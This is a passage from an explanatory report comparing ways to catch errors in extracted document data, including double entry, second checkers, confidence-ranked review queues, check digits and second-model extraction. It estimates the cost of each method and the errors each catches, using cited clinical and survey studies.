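| A person finds the values in medical records | 6.57% (5.51–7.72) | 70–2,784 |
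| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% (0.21–1.60) | 2–358 |
| One person types from a form | 0.29% (0.24–0.35) | 4–650 |
| Two people type, a third settles differences | 0.14% (0.08–0.20) | 4–33 |

Here double entry only halves the error rate, a much smaller benefit than in the experiments. But the methods were used on different forms in different organisations, and very few of the papers were controlled comparisons. The ranges may be more informative than the averages. The lowest error rates for single and double entry are the same, but the highest rate for single entry is about 20 times the highest for double entry. An organisation with excellent typists may gain little from adding a second typist, but double entry protects an organisation that doesn't know how good its typists are from a very high error rate.

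The top row matters for blind re-entry because documents such as invoices are not tidy forms. Finding the invoice date among four dates on a page is more like reading medical records than copying a form. If the person re-entering the data gets 6.57 percent of fields wrong and the machine gets 1 percent wrong, 10,000 fields produce about 740 disagreements, and the machine is wrong in only one in eight of them. The arbiter has nearly four times as much work as in the first example and finds slightly fewer machine errors. Clear written rules about which date to type would help more here than extra speed.

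Typists who copy plain numbers do much better. In *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* (Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues, 2020), two clerks separately typed parasite egg counts from the paper forms of four drug trials. They differed on 201 of 28,980 entries, or 0.7 percent. If they were equally accurate and seldom made the same mistake, each got about 0.35 percent wrong, almost exactly the rate in the Japanese registry. If values typed this accurately were compared with those from a machine that is 99 percent accurate, the machine would be wrong in about three of every four disagreements. An arbiter who notices this might start siding with the typist out of habit, which is another reason to hide where each value came from.

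### Mistakes that survive, and the cost of typing

A wrong value survives blind re-entry when the typist makes the same mistake as the machine. In the Japanese registry, 11.7 percent of the first typist's errors escaped, although the second typist should have gone wrong on only about one in 300 of them if their mistakes were unrelated. Most of the escapes must therefore have had a shared cause, such as handwriting that both typists misread. Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (2008), in *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, found that some of the errors in their databases came from misinterpreting the original document, which a second reader can easily do in the same way.

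For extracted data, this means perhaps a dozen of the 100 machine errors would remain instead of one. A person and a machine may share fewer mistakes than two people do, since software does not make typing slips. They could share more in fields where the page is misleading, for example when a due date is printed where the invoice date usually goes.

The larger objection to re-entry is that it takes more time and brings back the typing the organisation bought the software to avoid. In Kawado and colleagues' study, double entry took 74.8 hours, 29 percent longer than reading aloud, which took 57.9. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* also found double entry the slowest method, though it cites one study in which double entry was the fastest. At 600 fields an hour, comparing 10,000 fields takes about 17 hours. If re-entry takes 29 percent longer, it needs about 21.5 hours, plus 1.7 hours for the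 arbiter at half a minute per disagreement.

Some clinical trial units have decided that double entry isn't worth it. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) describes a cancer trial whose staff typed each form once, with automatic checks. The reasoning was that typing twice doubles the time and cost for a small gain in accuracy. When the drug's maker wanted to use the results to apply for a licence, staff checked the database against the forms and found errors in 0.47 percent of 7,686 key values and 0.18 percent of 59,261 others. Correcting these errors, and making other corrections from patients' hospital notes, did not change the estimated benefit of the drug.

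That reasoning is sound for a trial, which averages over hundreds of patients, but weaker for a lender, because a payment to the wrong account doesn't average out. A lender can limit the extra work by re-entering only the fields where an error does the most harm. Typing the account number and net pay from 250 payslips, 500 fields in all, takes about an hour.

### When a second checker helps

Instead of a typist, an organisation can add another checker who looks at the same prefilled values. If each misses 30 percent of the errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 9 percent. But two checkers tend to miss the same hard errors, as in the capture-recapture example. If *m* is the chance that one checker misses a particular error, and two equally good checkers work separately, the share that both miss is

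(average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The variance is zero only if every error is equally hard to see. Suppose that, of 100 errors, 80 are fairly visible and 20 are plausible values from the wrong line, and that each checker misses 15 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second. The average miss rate is still 30 percent, but 18 errors get past both checkers, instead of the nine that would if all were equally hard to see. About 16 of those 18 are plausible values from the wrong line, and a third checker with the same miss rates would find few of them.

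A second check works less well when the same person does it. With both methods in the Japanese registry, the error detection rate was about 20 percentage points lower when the operator who had typed the values checked them than when a different operator did.

A second checker who starts from data the first has corrected sees even fewer errors and knows that someone has already looked. If the two checkers each see the original values, without seeing the other's decisions, both work with data that has a 1 percent error rate. If either objects to a value, it should be checked against the source page again, because a majority vote can make misses more common.

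For fields that need judgement, a blind second reading produces many disagreements for an arbiter to settle. Vlaminck and colleagues had a second technician re-read 450 microscope slides without knowing the first technician's counts. The two readings differed by more than the allowed margin on 65 slides (14.4 percent), which a third technician then read. The clerks who typed the results disagreed about one-twentieth as often.

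Giving the second person a different job would probably reduce shared misses further. One checker could compare the form with the page while the other starts from the page and looks for items missing from the form. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

### A queue with more errors in it

An organisation can also raise the share of errors among the fields people check by sending them only the fields most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software gives each value a confidence score, and the 1,000 lowest-scoring of the 10,000 fields hold 80 of the 100 errors. A person who checks only those fields sees an error prevalence of 8 percent. The other 9,000 fields hold the remaining 20 errors, a prevalence of 0.22 percent.

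If the checker misses 20 percent of the errors in the queue, they catch 64 in under two hours. Someone who compares all 10,000 values and misses 30 percent catches 70 in about 17 hours. The queue is much more efficient, but its 8 percent error rate still counts as low prevalence in search research, so the queue should weaken the effect without removing it.

Few confidence scores sort errors that well. A common measure is the probability that a wrong value has a lower score than a right one, which is 0.5 for random scores. A queue like the one above needs at least 0.85. Ahuja measured it for four language models on six kinds of financial document work. The average was 0.63 when the models cited a source passage and stated their confidence. It was 0.65 when they also re-read their own output, and on summaries it was only about 0.52. If the scores follow bell curves, a figure of 0.63 puts about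 21 of the 100 errors in the least certain 1,000 fields. The queue then has about 2 percent prevalence, and the other 79 errors are in fields that nobody checks.

Ahuja also calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep errors in the unreviewed part below 1 percent of all values. Ahuja set the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Without a stated confidence, people had to review everything. With citations and confidence, they had to review 49 percent, and errors stayed below the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. When the model also checked itself, they had to review 44 percent, and errors stayed below the limit in 16 of 20, but this version took 2.3 times as long as the plain one. A difference of one configuration in 20 can't support Ahuja's conclusion that only the self-checking version fails the limit.

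The 49 percent figure is a poor guide for extracted data for two reasons. First, the calculation leaves out errors that reviewers miss. The models got 5.2 percent of values wrong. If errors in the unreviewed half make up 1 percent of all values and reviewers miss 30 percent of the other errors, about 2.3 percent of all values stay wrong. Second, data that are already 99 percent accurate meet the 1 percent limit without any review, so a lender with such data would need a stricter limit.

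*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated two ways of building the queue of items that staff double-check before paying US food benefits to a household. One ranks cases by risk and has staff search the riskiest. The other has a language model flag particular discrepancies in the documents. In the simulation, risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as using both together.

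Much of this result depends on the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80 percent of flags are right, that staff need five minutes per flag and correct 80 percent of the real errors, and that a search takes ten minutes for each part of a case and succeeds half the time. The advantage persisted when he varied the assumptions, but nobody has measured how well people handle such flags. The model can't flag income that an applicant never mentioned, because no document shows it.

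### Totals, check digits and other rules

Rules can select records for a queue without a confidence score. If gross pay minus the listed deductions doesn't equal net pay, at least one of those figures is probably wrong. When the calculation uses five figures, the person checking them faces an error prevalence of at least 20 percent.

Check digits are a stricter test. An international bank account number contains two digits chosen so that the whole number, once rearranged and converted to digits, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Misreading one digit changes the number by between 1 and 9 times a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 97, so the misread number always fails the check. Swapping two different neighbouring digits changes it by 9 times their difference times a power of ten, so that also always fails. A random wrong number passes about one time in 97. But the employer's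 own account number, taken from the wrong line, always passes because it is valid.

A second source can catch some of those errors. A bank statement shows which account received the salary and how much arrived. Last month's payslip shows a year-to-date total, which should equal this month's year-to-date total minus this month's pay.

Rules that only look for unusual values are less reliable. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* (Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues, 2008) compared records from a Greek health survey that a computer had flagged as unlikely with random records from the same survey. One person had typed all 6,446 questionnaires.

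| Field | Wrong among flagged values | Wrong among random values |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 11 of 416 (2.6%) | 1 of 800 (0.1%) |
| Number of children | 12 of 223 (5.4%) | 9 of 800 (1.1%) |
| Age at marriage | 5 of 336 (1.5%) | 15 of 424 (3.5%) |

In the first two fields, errors were 5 to 20 times more common among flagged values than among random ones. For age at marriage, the flagged values were wrong less often than the random ones, though chance could explain the difference. People do marry at unusual ages, and a mistyped age often looks ordinary.

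Garza and colleagues argue that programmed checks probably work better than people who verify scanned data by eye, citing error rates of 16.4 to 30 percent in studies of human inspection. They are surely right about arithmetic and check digits. But the errors that programmed checks miss are rarer and more plausible, so a person who still checks everything afterwards has a harder job than before.

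### A second model in place of the typist

A second model can extract the same fields without seeing the first model's answers, and an arbiter can settle the differences. This is blind re-entry without manual typing, and it catches fewer errors when the two models share more mistakes. If the second model also gets 1 percent of fields wrong and repeats 30 of the first one's 100 errors, the models disagree on about 140 fields. The arbiter settles these in just over an hour, and the first model is wrong in half of them. If the second model repeats 60 of the errors, the models disagree on only 80 fields, and the 60 shared errors enter the database without the arbiter seeing them.

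Different models make some of the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors. Most of the questions were multiple choice, which limits the number of possible wrong answers, so models may make the same mistakes less often when they read payslips.

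To test models as reviewers of finished work, Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an Anthropic model. Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent.

The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than two different ones. A cheaper model from Google did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Planted faults in code, such as missing functions, are harder to define than a wrong pay date, and newer models may find more of them. Even the best of these pairs missed more than four errors in ten, which is poor for a safeguard that runs without people.

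Model reviewers are weakest at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues gave model judges pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, and counted how often the judge gave the faulty note the lower score. Judges did so in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when information had been added or altered, depending on the judge's design, but in only 50 to 63 percent when information had been omitted, which is close to chance. Different wording, voting and automatic tuning of the instructions didn't produce usable detection.

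It helped to make the model first list every fact in the consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note. Two versions of this method found 24.6 and 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7 and 6.2 percent of complete notes. For a payslip, the second model would list every deduction on the page and compare that list with the form. This is close to a second extraction, so a second extraction looks like a better use of the second model than asking it to review the first model's answers.

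### The fields nobody looks at

Every such queue leaves out some fields, like the 9,000 fields with 20 errors in the earlier example. Comparing all of them with their sources takes 15 hours. If the checker misses 40 percent of errors this rare, they will catch 12, which works out to about 75 minutes of checking per error caught. That isn't worthwhile if an escaped error takes only 25 minutes to fix.

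Leaving the remainder unchecked is risky because a new supplier's layout or a new version of the model could raise its error rate without anyone noticing. Two medical projects dealt with this by sampling. *Quality control of phenotypic forms data* (Perdue, Albret and colleagues, 2010) describes a diabetes study in which staff re-typed 5 percent of the forms each quarter. If more than 0.5 percent of the fields on any type of form were wrong, the regional office had to compare that quarter's forms of that type with the paper originals. The cancer trial that Embleton-Thirsk and colleagues describe checked its key values for every patient and the rest for about 5 percent of patients, and used the same 0.5 percent threshold for extending the check to everyone.

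A 5 percent sample of the 9,000 fields is 450 fields, about an hour of blind typing. At an error rate of 0.22 percent, the sample contains one error on average, and it takes three or more to reach the 0.5 percent threshold for a full check. Under a Poisson distribution, a batch with the usual error rate would trigger a full check about one time in 12. If the error rate in the remainder had risen to 1 percent, the sample would trigger a full check about five times in six. These figures assume that the typist finds every error in the sample and that errors don't cluster.

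### What each option costs

The table applies each method to the same 10,000 fields with 100 errors. Comparing 600 fields takes an hour, and typing them takes 29 percent longer. Correcting a value or settling a disagreement takes half a minute. One checker misses 30 percent of the errors, or 20 percent in the queue with more errors, and the arbiter is right 95 percent of the time. The rules are assumed to expose 30 errors, each of which takes a minute to trace.

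| Method | Hours of work | Errors caught, of 100 | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person compares every value | 17 | 70 | 15 |
| Two people separately compare every value | 34 | 82–91 | 22–25 |
| Blind re-entry and an arbiter | 23 | 84–94 | 15–17 |
| Checking the 1,000 least certain values, good scores | 2.2 | 64 | 2 |
| Checking the 1,000 least certain values, weak scores | 1.8 | 15 | 7 |
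| Second model and an arbiter | 0.7–1.2 | 38–66 | 1 |
| Totals and check digits | 0.5 | 28 | 1 |

The ranges show how much the results depend on shared mistakes. The table leaves out correct values that people change to wrong ones. Including these would worsen the results most for methods in which someone compares every value.

On these assumptions, blind re-entry catches more errors than one person comparing every value, and takes about the same time per error caught. It also catches at least about as many as two people comparing separately, with a third less work. Choosing between blind re-entry and a second model is harder. Blind re-entry catches 94 errors and the second model catches 66, but re-entry takes 22 more hours, or about 47 minutes for each extra error. That is too long for most fields, where an escaped error wastes 25 minutes, but worthwhile for an account number if a payment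 to a stranger takes days to recover. If the two models share 60 of the 100 errors, the extra time falls to about 24 minutes per error, and typing everything roughly breaks even.

A lender can find out how many errors its two models share by having someone type one batch of 10,000 fields blind. About 100 errors would be enough to distinguish an overlap of 30 percent from one of 60 percent. The typing takes 23 hours and has to be repeated only when one of the models changes.
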